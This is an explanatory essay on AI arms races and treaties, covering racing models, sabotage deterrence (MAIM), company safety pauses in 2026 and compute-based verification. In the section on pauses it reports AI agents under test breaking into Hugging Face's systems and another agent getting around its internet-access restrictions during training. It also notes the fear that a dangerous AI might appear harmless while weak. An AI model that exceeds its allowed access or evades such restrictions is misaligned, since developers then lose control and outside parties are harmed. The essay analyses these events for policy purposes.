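Shulman and Armstrong had promised that their full paper would include a mathematical model. A similar model appeared in 2013 in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for the Future of Humanity Institute. According to MIRI, the journal *AI & Society* had published the report by July 2015.

In the model, any number of teams race to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has a measure called *enmity*, written *e*, which runs from 0 to 1. As a commenter explains under Armstrong's forum post *AI arms race*, a team's own safe victory is worth 1, another team's is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0. The *v* in the example above is therefore 1 − *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that builds on the model, gives a team's expected payoff as

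(1/*n*) × S + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × S

where *n* is the number of teams and S is the expected level of safety. With two careful teams and a 90 percent chance of safety, this is the same 0.45 × (1 + *v*) as before.

Armstrong and his co-authors found, as one would expect, that additional teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's.

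In a simple version with two teams, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if that team wins. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety finishes first. Each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 1.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. At that point, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning from 0.50 to about 0.51 but lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 0.50 to 0.49, so the team gains nothing.

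Now suppose that both teams know each other's skill and that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by going just below 0.3. The leader is secure only when it lowers its safety level to 0.2, because the other team could then win only with a safety level below zero, which is impossible. To be sure of winning, the leader must therefore choose a safety level no higher than its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the average safety level is also one third and the average risk of disaster is 67 percent.

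Teams with less enmity mind losing less, so they give up less safety to win. The leader's safety level can then rise to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety, and the average risk falls from 67 to about 19 percent.

The result on information seems to count against openness about teams' ability, but teams might react differently to knowing how careful their rivals are. In the two-project example, a project with *v* = 0.8 that could see its rival being careful would want to be careful too. Inspectors may therefore reduce the danger by reporting on safety work, but increase it by revealing that two projects are nearly tied.

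A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the teams in the model choose a safety level once and keep it until someone wins. Real laboratories can change course, and might become much more careful when their leaders believe that their current or upcoming work could kill everyone. The commenter thought this was a reason to doubt that learning about their own progress makes teams more reckless. The objection is good because a team that learns how far it has come may also learn how dangerous its system is, but in the model it can learn only whether it is likely to win.

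Another commenter asked whether the model was specific to AI, since it could equally describe a race for nuclear weapons. Armstrong and his critics discussed whether the comparison fits, and one reply was that coming second in a nuclear race isn't so bad and that the nuclear arms race didn't destroy the world. Shulman and Armstrong make a similar point in their 2011 abstract, where they say that nuclear powers have limited reason to fear a new one because they can deter each other and protect their allies.

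There is now a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Participants often chose unsafe development in every version, including one where the maximum risk was 90 percent. But the risk fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment shows how strongly speed attracts people, not whether they would endanger everyone else to win.

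### Would rivals let the leader finish?

Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with Shulman and Armstrong about why states want to win. In one of their examples, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research a hundred times faster than a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that the prospect would tempt states to take larger risks.

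Shulman and Armstrong imagined a leader having months or years of sole access to advanced AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage the project before then, because they would be in danger whether the leader kept control of its AI or lost it. Rivals could start by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with the training of its AI, attack its power and cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists and could discourage states from racing at all.

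A small chance of sabotage would change the incentives in the two-project example. When *v* is 0.2, rushing ahead of a careful rival is worth 0.60 and mutual caution is worth 0.54. Suppose the careful project can sometimes disable the hasty one and go on to win, an outcome worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the project that rushed. If sabotage works more than about one time in seven, rushing is worth less than mutual caution.

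This assumes that sabotage has no other drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could lead to nuclear war, for instance if a state fires missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes that its rival is training a dangerous system there. They also doubt that deterrence can last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make the same progress without huge data centres, and then there may be no obvious target. On this view, sabotage could allow more time for safety work or negotiations, but couldn't replace them.

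Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't in any state's interest, even the winner's. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then change them in two steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| What a state can expect | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If racing advocates are right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
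| With the dangers of a race included | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| If the winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Besides an AI that escapes control, Shulman and Armstrong list the misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, wars to stop a rival from building it, a series of smaller disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of these dangers. Addressing the others requires laws, institutions and agreements between countries, which take more time than a race allows.

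Still, the payoffs in the last row don't give a state enough reason to hold back. If its rival doesn't race, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival does race, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this conclusion by arguing that a state's choice affects its rival's. They argue that racing convinces the rival that it has to race too, and that a state that holds back can use deterrence or offers of cooperation to keep its rival from racing.

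Shulman and Armstrong's point about accidents gives states another reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a race between two states because of the dangers, but they lower the payoff for racing alone only because the winner may not dominate. A state that races alone also neglects safety, and its own AI can destroy it. If this lowers its payoff from 3 to 2.5, holding back is better whenever the chance that its rival holds back is above two-thirds.

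Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think states were racing in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers released their models for anyone to download. They also cited a study that found no good evidence that China was pursuing a race to AGI. Like Hanson in 2008, they feared that talk of a race could start one, and they noted that the American government's AI Action Plan already called winning the race "imperative".

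Shulman and Armstrong asked what states would do if they took AI's potential seriously, without claiming that a race had begun. A government may race because it expects others to, even if none has started. Chalmers saw a small sign of this reasoning at West Point, where people generally agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

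### Pledges and pauses in 2026

A reader of the 2011 abstract asked Shulman and Armstrong whether a race between companies also deserved attention. Since then, companies have provided the best evidence of how developers behave when caution could mean losing their lead.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the result of the 2013 model, in which the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Shulman and Armstrong would also have expected this from a developer that takes the risks seriously but doesn't trust its rivals to do the same.

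There is a reasonable argument for pausing only with a large lead. In the two-project example, a careful project loses to a hasty one, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent whether or not the careful project joins the race. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may do more good by staying near the front. But every company can think this about itself, and if they all follow this rule, nobody pauses when the race is close.

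Events that summer suggested the opposite. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI (September 2026) wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

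In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the company would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use software tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

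These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes caution impossible. OpenAI stopped work without a treaty or waiting for every rival to do the same. The pauses also support the commenter's objection that laboratories can raise their safety levels during a race. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that voluntary pauses by industry couldn't change the struggle between governments for military dominance, and nothing in these events contradicts that. But the pauses show that an alarming incident can change a developer's plans within weeks.

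Incidents in which a company's agents break into another firm's computers are a weaker test of Shulman and Armstrong's claim about shared risk. The company faces lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Because it bears much of the harm from its own carelessness, it has good reason to stop even if it doesn't care about anyone else. A small chance of human extinction gives a developer less reason to stop, because there may be no warning incident and the developer bears only a tiny share of the harm.

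The companies also had less to lose by pausing than the states Shulman and Armstrong had in mind. A company that stops some of its training for two weeks may lose customers, but it can expect to still be in business when it starts again. A government that believed its rival was about to gain fifty years of weapons research in six months would give up about four years of that research with every two-week pause.

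## Shulman and Armstrong on verifying and enforcing a treaty (2009–2011)

If a short lead in AI can be decisive, states have reason both to race and to sign a treaty. But Shulman and Armstrong thought a ban would give up large civilian benefits, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

### What a ban would cost

Shulman and Armstrong expected each small advance in AI to bring economic and humanitarian gains far larger than its near-term drawbacks. A government that restricted AI would immediately lose those gains to reduce a danger that is distant, unfamiliar and hard to predict. It would also forgo the potential benefits of superhuman AI, which could greatly improve health and wealth and help with other dangers such as climate change. They concluded that a ban would probably need strong evidence of very high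 risk in the near term.

Convincing evidence of danger may arrive too late. Suppose governments need five years to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors, but the evidence appears only three years before the first dangerous system. If they wait for the evidence, the treaty will be ready two years after that system appears.

Shulman and Armstrong were more hopeful about an agreement that lets development continue under stricter safety rules, with all powers sharing the benefits. Such an agreement delays the benefits instead of giving them up, and sharing them weakens the reason to race.

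### Why cheating would be hard to find and harder to punish

Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Both were common in 2011, and the computers that might run a secret AI project looked like a bank's computers. Inspectors would therefore need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every country in the agreement.

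Finding a violation might also achieve little. Other states can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, because a country with a few bombs still needs to trade and its rivals can still deter it. A secret intelligence explosion, however, could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10 to a state and that sanctions would cost it 15. In the nuclear case, if inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching the state sooner or later, sanctions cost it 12 on average, and cheating doesn't pay. In the AI case, only early detection counts. If inspectors catch the state before its project finishes, it loses the prize and pays the 15. If they catch it afterwards, it keeps the prize and ignores the sanctions. With a probability *q* of early detection, cheating is worth

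(1 − *q*) × 10 − *q* × 15 = 10 − 25*q*

and it pays whenever *q* is below 40 percent. If the prize is worth 100, because it includes lasting military dominance, cheating pays unless inspectors have at least an 87 percent chance of catching the project in time.

The problem is smaller if the violator needs years to turn its new designs into weapons, since its rivals can use those years to impose sanctions or attack.

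### Do higher stakes make agreement easier?

Shulman and Armstrong gave two reasons for hope. One was that states have more to gain from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one, so they might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Merely developing an AI that can start an intelligence explosion endangers every state, either through an accident or because its owner comes to dominate the rest.

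The risk of an accident supports a treaty better than the risk of domination does. An accident would kill the cheaters along with everyone else, so the more likely one is, the less a secret project is worth. But the more a state has to fear from a dominant rival, the more it could gain by becoming dominant itself, and in the calculation above, a larger gain raises the detection rate that a treaty needs. High stakes therefore help a treaty most when governments mainly fear losing control of AI, and may not help at all when they mainly fear each other.

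Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a much weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would only warn each other before large training runs. Both might want this if each expects development to continue and neither thinks a small lead will last. If a large enough lead brings a permanent advantage, the trailing country may still welcome the warning, but the leader has no reason to give it.

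### Who would control an AI that enforces the rules?

Shulman and Armstrong's other reason for hope was that early AI systems might make verification and enforcement easier. If these systems caused no catastrophe themselves but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules from then on. The world could then "go slow" on the later, more dangerous steps.

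The proposal would make the later stages safer, but it wouldn't prevent the race to build the early systems. Enforcement could begin only after somebody had won a decisive advantage without an accident, which would take good luck. The proposal would be most useful if the early systems were fairly safe and the great danger came afterwards.

The abstract leaves open who would control the enforcing AI. If one country did, the others would be obeying a foreign power that they could neither resist nor replace. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, possibly including totalitarianism. A country that can shut down every rival AI project on safety grounds can also shut down projects that threaten only its own position. Its rivals would have little reason to trust it not to do so, and if they saw the monopoly coming, they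 would have reason to race or to attack first.

Joint control would address some of these fears, but it needs an agreement about who runs the computers and what happens when the owners disagree. If every government has a veto, each can block enforcement against itself, but if a majority decides, it may disarm the minority. Whoever physically holds the computers might also seize sole control during a crisis. States would have to settle all this before the AI gave anyone a decisive advantage, because afterwards the winner would have much less need to compromise.

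A third possibility is to let the AI enforce the rules on its own, with no government able to redirect it. This removes the danger of a dishonest owner but requires enormous trust in the AI. Its makers would have tested it before it was powerful enough to police every country, and Shulman and Armstrong feared that a dangerous AI might look harmless while it was still weak.

A more modest version avoids much of the difficulty. Governments could use ordinary AI systems to search satellite pictures, shipping records and computer logs for signs of a secret project, but decide themselves how to respond. Such systems need no decisive advantage, and rival governments could each run their own. They would help find violations, but would not help punish a violator that is already too strong.

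### Brain emulation as a way to gain time

Shulman also worked with the researcher Anna Salamon on the idea that whole brain emulation might make the transition to AGI safer. Salamon presented their work in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which MIRI later put online as an undated transcript. She argued that emulation "can ease coordination" among developers in an arms race.

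She argued mainly that emulated researchers could give the leader in an AI race time to be careful, which Shulman and Armstrong had feared a race would not allow. If the leader had a four-year lead, like the American lead with the nuclear bomb, and could run these researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would experience four thousand years of work before the rival caught up. A safety problem that needs fifty years of research would take them about eighteen days.

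Salamon gave several other reasons to expect emulations to be careful. They would resemble people, so their makers could plan safety measures before the technology arrived. Copies of one person might cooperate more easily than strangers. Emulations might think long-term because they could live indefinitely, and they would already have seen radical technological change. An organization could also test the same emulated person many times from the same starting point, then assign them a narrow, closely watched role. Salamon recognized that moral objections might prevent this.

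Her more technical point was that as computers get faster, AI programs speed up and an ordinary researcher has less time to understand what the programs are doing. Emulations run on the same computers, so they speed up too, and the AI programs they study don't get any faster from their point of view.

Most of this helps a single project to be careful but does much less to help two governments trust each other. A leader with four thousand years of extra research time has the kind of advantage Shulman and Armstrong expected to make its rivals desperate, and the rivals can't tell whether it is spending the time on safety or on weapons. The lead also has to be real, and the leader has to know about it, since a project that wrongly believes its rival is a week behind will still hurry.

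Salamon acknowledged many of the dangers. Copies of a single person might take over through business or hacking, and a dictator could keep resetting emulated workers to a moment when they were loyal. Competition might gradually remove the human values that made emulations attractive. Emulation would also not be a lasting alternative to AGI, because emulated researchers could build AGI faster than people can.

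She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires fast computers, detailed brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans, and she thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. But progress in all three also helps people build AI that imitates the brain. AI developers have since trained large models on text, pictures and computer code without waiting for neuroscience, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

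### From computers to chip factories

Shulman and Armstrong treated computing hardware as something any AI project could easily get. In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern looked at where that hardware comes from. *Slowing Moore's Law*, since revised, argues that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips becoming more powerful and cheaper.

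The argument is that emulation needs far more computing power than was then available, and that getting it depends on further progress in chips. That progress depends in turn on a few extremely expensive factories. A terrorist group would find a factory hard to destroy, but a state can close or regulate one, so states acting together could slow the whole process.

Gwern's figures show how concentrated the chip industry had become. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could produce an older generation of chips, with features 130 nanometres wide, but only five could produce the newest, at about 20 nanometres. A new factory cost around $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010.

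Gwern argued that moving production into smaller, hidden factories would not work well as a way to evade regulation, because making chips on a huge scale saves so much money. Small factories would produce expensive chips and improve slowly, and slowing progress was the purpose of the regulation anyway. A harder problem for regulation is that the countries with the factories would have to agree to close them, and those countries have the most to lose from doing so.

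In the essay, Gwern considers whether governments could slow chip progress but does not argue that they should. More expensive computing would hurt poor countries and slow economic growth, which also causes deaths. Gwern was mainly interested in which technology would arrive first. Slower hardware progress would delay emulation, making it more likely that AGI built from new software ideas would come before it.

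That last expectation has not held up well. AI systems improved in the 2020s largely because developers trained them with far more computing power, so controlling chips turned out to be more useful for slowing AGI than for slowing emulation.

### What inspectors could look for now

Researchers at MIRI, Shulman's former institute, have since drafted a treaty based on this fact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers recognized that governments didn't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

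Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, so inspectors have large equipment to look for. They can also follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Scher and colleagues point out that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

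The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The limit is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Computation used for training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

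The ban would have covered training runs as large as some that had already taken place when Scher and colleagues wrote, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Existing models would stay in use, and the coalition could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft would therefore require governments to give up less than the outright ban that Shulman and Armstrong thought they would reject.

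As the first step of inspection, every member would have to register each group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 together in 2025) and place it in a declared facility within 120 days. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Officials would also track new chips from production to installation.

Inspectors at the declared facilities would then check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training a large model takes much faster connections than running a finished one, so chips with slow connections could still run finished models but would be of little use for large-scale training. If inspectors couldn't verify what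 a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Secret facilities are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily governments could find them and give a figure for how quickly 16 H100s could train a model. The times in the table follow from that figure, assuming larger groups of chips work just as efficiently.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding them |
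|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Intelligence services could probably find them |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Finding smaller groups may be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | The draft allows them without monitoring |

A country could thus break the limit with chips that its rivals might never find. But the limit leaves a large margin, because a training run a thousand times bigger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 1,000 hidden chips about 32 years. If superintelligence needs a run of that size, a country that cheated would have to use a data centre large enough for others to see, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it before the training ended. This answers much of the 2011 argument about verification, as long as dangerous AI needs that much computation.

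The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, an executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The rule is therefore weakest for the two countries most able to build superintelligence, which are the ones the treaty most needs to inspect.

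Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two countries rely on their own intelligence services and act without the council's approval. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could impose sanctions, sabotage the project's computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This meets Shulman and Armstrong's demand for enforcement before the project finishes, but a government about to lose its best data centre may not keep to that agreement.

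### When better algorithms make the limit too high

A limit on computation becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The banned level is 100 times the unmonitored level, so at that rate better methods would close the gap in a little over four years. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need about 10²², and someone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without telling anyone.

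Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

The coalition could lower its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring may be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked. They would instead ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Even a partly effective ban could provide useful time. If it cut progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the same gap would take more than eleven years to close.

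But enforcing a ban on research requires monitoring researchers, which Shulman and Armstrong considered very intrusive. Under the draft, officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is far fewer people than Shulman and Armstrong seem to have had in mind. The monitoring is weakest against a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be harder to notice than a large project. The draft also offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best chance of finding such a team.

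A limit on training also does little about models that already exist. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without further training if it uses more computation on each problem, and therefore regards a large training run as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a measure of what AI can do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models couldn't obviously do much to help build superintelligence. They warned that once models could, inspectors would have a much harder job, because inspectors would have to check what people use AI for as well as how they train it.

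### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Governments may refuse inspections even if inspectors could find what they need. Daley uses two ideas from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to help explain when governments will allow them. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. *Integration* is how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more about the country's other activities when integration is high.

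| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could check the limits | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment: states accept close inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: American and Soviet talks failed |

AI seems to belong in the same category as anti-satellite weapons. The same model can translate a menu or an intercepted message, and armies and businesses both use AI for many purposes. A treaty that banned only military AI would need inspectors to examine both military and civilian systems in depth.

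The draft by Scher and colleagues largely avoids the need to tell them apart, because its limit applies to any large training run, whatever the model is for. Inspectors still have to distinguish large-scale training from other uses of the same chips, partly by measuring power and network traffic. This makes AI more like uranium enrichment, where inspectors measure a physical quantity.

Daley points out that one data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organizes its work. Even a short list of totals can reveal a lot when an analyst combines it with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Better AI makes that analysis easier, so using AI to check compliance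 also makes inspections more useful to spies.

Daley fears that these problems make each other worse. A country that worries about spying hands over less data, so its rival becomes less sure that the country is complying. The rival's politicians then demand closer inspections, which increases the worry about spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

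To slow this cycle, Daley wants inspections designed to establish whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing what the run was for. This has not yet been proven to work against a determined government.

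Until then, inspection is safest at a large site that does only one kind of work. Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which limits what inspectors can learn. At sensitive military and intelligence sites, they would allow less physical access and use more automatic monitoring. This exception makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also gives a government an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

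How much a country must reveal also depends on the kind of rule being verified. To show that its chips are not training a large model, a country may need to reveal little more than their connections and power use. But to get approval for a medium-sized run under the draft, it would have to let inspectors see all the training code and data. Shulman and Armstrong thought governments would more readily accept an agreement that allowed careful development than one that banned it. Such an agreement may expose more secrets, though, because inspectors would have much more to examine.

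## McGinnis on why a treaty would fail (2010)

Shulman and Armstrong held out some hope for a treaty on AI, though they thought it would be hard to verify and harder to enforce. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought a treaty was hopeless. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), a sixteen-page essay in a law review's online supplement, he argued that the American government should instead speed up AI research and fund a kind of AI that wouldn't endanger people. The essay makes a strong early case against arms control for AI.

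McGinnis cited a forecast that computer hardware would match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, and he found it plausible that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence. Joy had started from similar forecasts and concluded that people should give up the research, but McGinnis thought they couldn't.

### Why giving up AI looked futile

McGinnis began with military power, which depends more and more on computers. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He thought robots might do most of the fighting in wars twenty or twenty-five years later. A country that stopped improving AI would therefore fall behind militarily.

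McGinnis argued that the whole world would lose if the United States stopped developing AI on its own. In his view, the United States keeps the peace for everyone because it gains more than any other country from the prosperity that peace brings. If the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have a greater incentive to develop it.

The remaining option was a global agreement, which McGinnis expected to fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a hostile government out of weapons that bring it strength and prestige. He also thought international institutions could not verify a ban on such weapons. A ban on AI would be even harder to verify, because building a bomb takes roughly the resources of a state, while researchers can pursue many possible routes to AI in a college or even a garage. A government would struggle to enforce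 the ban on its own residents.

McGinnis also rejected Joy's proposal that scientists swear an oath not to work on dangerous AI. He argued that many would refuse because they don't share Joy's fears. Governments wouldn't let the others keep their word, and companies would pay them well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply would have trouble, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI. This last objection applies to any rule that bans research by subject, but much less to a limit on something measurable, such as training computation.

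The claim about garages has held up worst. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, assumes that four American companies will invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. No rogue state can match that, so a treaty on the most advanced AI would mainly have to bind the United States and China. But copying costs less than going first. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including developers of freely available models, would match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software, and found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

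### Why McGinnis didn't fear AI itself

McGinnis thought Joy's fear rested on a mistake about where the desire for power comes from. Animals put their own welfare first because animals that did so left more offspring. AI has no such history, so it needn't want to evade control. McGinnis allowed that a will to power might still arise if developers created AI through a kind of tournament, in which each version advances by defeating others, or might emerge unexpectedly from some line of research. Otherwise, he thought the greatest problem was indifference, since an AI might harm people if its goals didn't rule it out. He considered indifference much easier to cure than malice because programmers can make an AI weigh human values.

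McGinnis was right that an intelligent AI need not have human motives. But Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources also applies to an AI that is indifferent to humans. Controlling an AI's values has also proved harder than McGinnis expected. Developers today shape those values through training rather than writing them into code. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well and is closer to McGinnis's tournament than to ordinary programming.

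McGinnis was equally relaxed about robots in war. He argued that soldiers often kill to protect themselves, so an army that risks only machines could use stun guns instead of lethal weapons, and the law could demand more care for civilians. Ferguson points to Ukraine, where AI has made drones more lethal and the death rate at the front is exceptionally high. An army may take fewer precautions to protect its robots than its soldiers, but it still wants to destroy the enemy.

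McGinnis also wanted to speed AI up because it could help governments judge every other technology. Few of the people who first built energy-hungry machines suspected that they might warm the earth, and even in the 1930s a scientist who raised the possibility seemed eccentric. Nanotechnology or biotechnology might do damage much sooner after its invention. AI could sort the data, run simulations and act as a "fire alarm". It could also show that a feared invention was harmless, so that governments didn't ban it by mistake. He thought AI was unusual in this respect, because progress in nanotechnology doesn't directly help anyone assess biotechnology.

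AI can also help people create the dangers it is supposed to detect. Ferguson describes a leading technologist's worry that a model without safeguards could design a lethal biological weapon. Detecting such dangers doesn't require a race to superhuman AI, since McGinnis himself expected useful analysis from systems that never exceed human intelligence. A treaty that banned only the largest training runs would leave those systems in use.

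### What arms control has and hasn't stopped

McGinnis compared an AI treaty with nuclear disarmament, the most ambitious kind of arms control. Governments have more often settled for limits on weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to hold their missile launchers at existing levels and restrict missile defences. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* notes that the agreements of the 1970s still let both sides expand their nuclear forces. Real reductions came only with the INF and START treaties, largely because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,300 today.

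Nuclear limits can work without complete disarmament because a state with a thousand warheads can deter one with two thousand, so a little cheating makes little difference. A limit on AI would have to be set at a level where both sides feel safe and from which neither could suddenly start an intelligence explosion. If no such level exists, McGinnis's comparison with disarmament is the right one.

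The political scientist Ted Greenwood supplied stronger evidence for McGinnis's conclusion than McGinnis did. In a 1986 work that Tomasik quotes in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Greenwood found no case in which an arms agreement had held back a technology that the United States wanted and was able to develop while the agreement lasted. He thought agreements might have restrained Soviet programmes in one area, the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles. A year later he called the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, arguably more significant. But that treaty ended one use of a known technology, whereas a treaty against an intelligence explosion would have to stop a new technology from being developed.

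Other treaties fit the same pattern. Scoville (1977), writing about the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, observed that no country had plans to put them there. He credited the space treaty with ending the design studies that almost every aerospace company had been producing. Even a ban on something nobody wants can therefore keep people from coming to want it.

Greenwood's finding is weaker evidence against an AI treaty than it looks, because a government may want a weapon only because its rivals might build it first. A treaty can remove that reason, though it can't do much about a government that wants the weapon whatever its rivals do. If two governments would each rather go slowly as long as the other does too, they may sign a treaty, stop wanting the technology and keep their word. A historian might later conclude that the treaty hadn't blocked anything they wanted,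 even though they would have raced without it. So the record suggests that an AI treaty will fail if governments want an intelligence explosion for its own sake, but it is much weaker evidence about governments that race out of fear.

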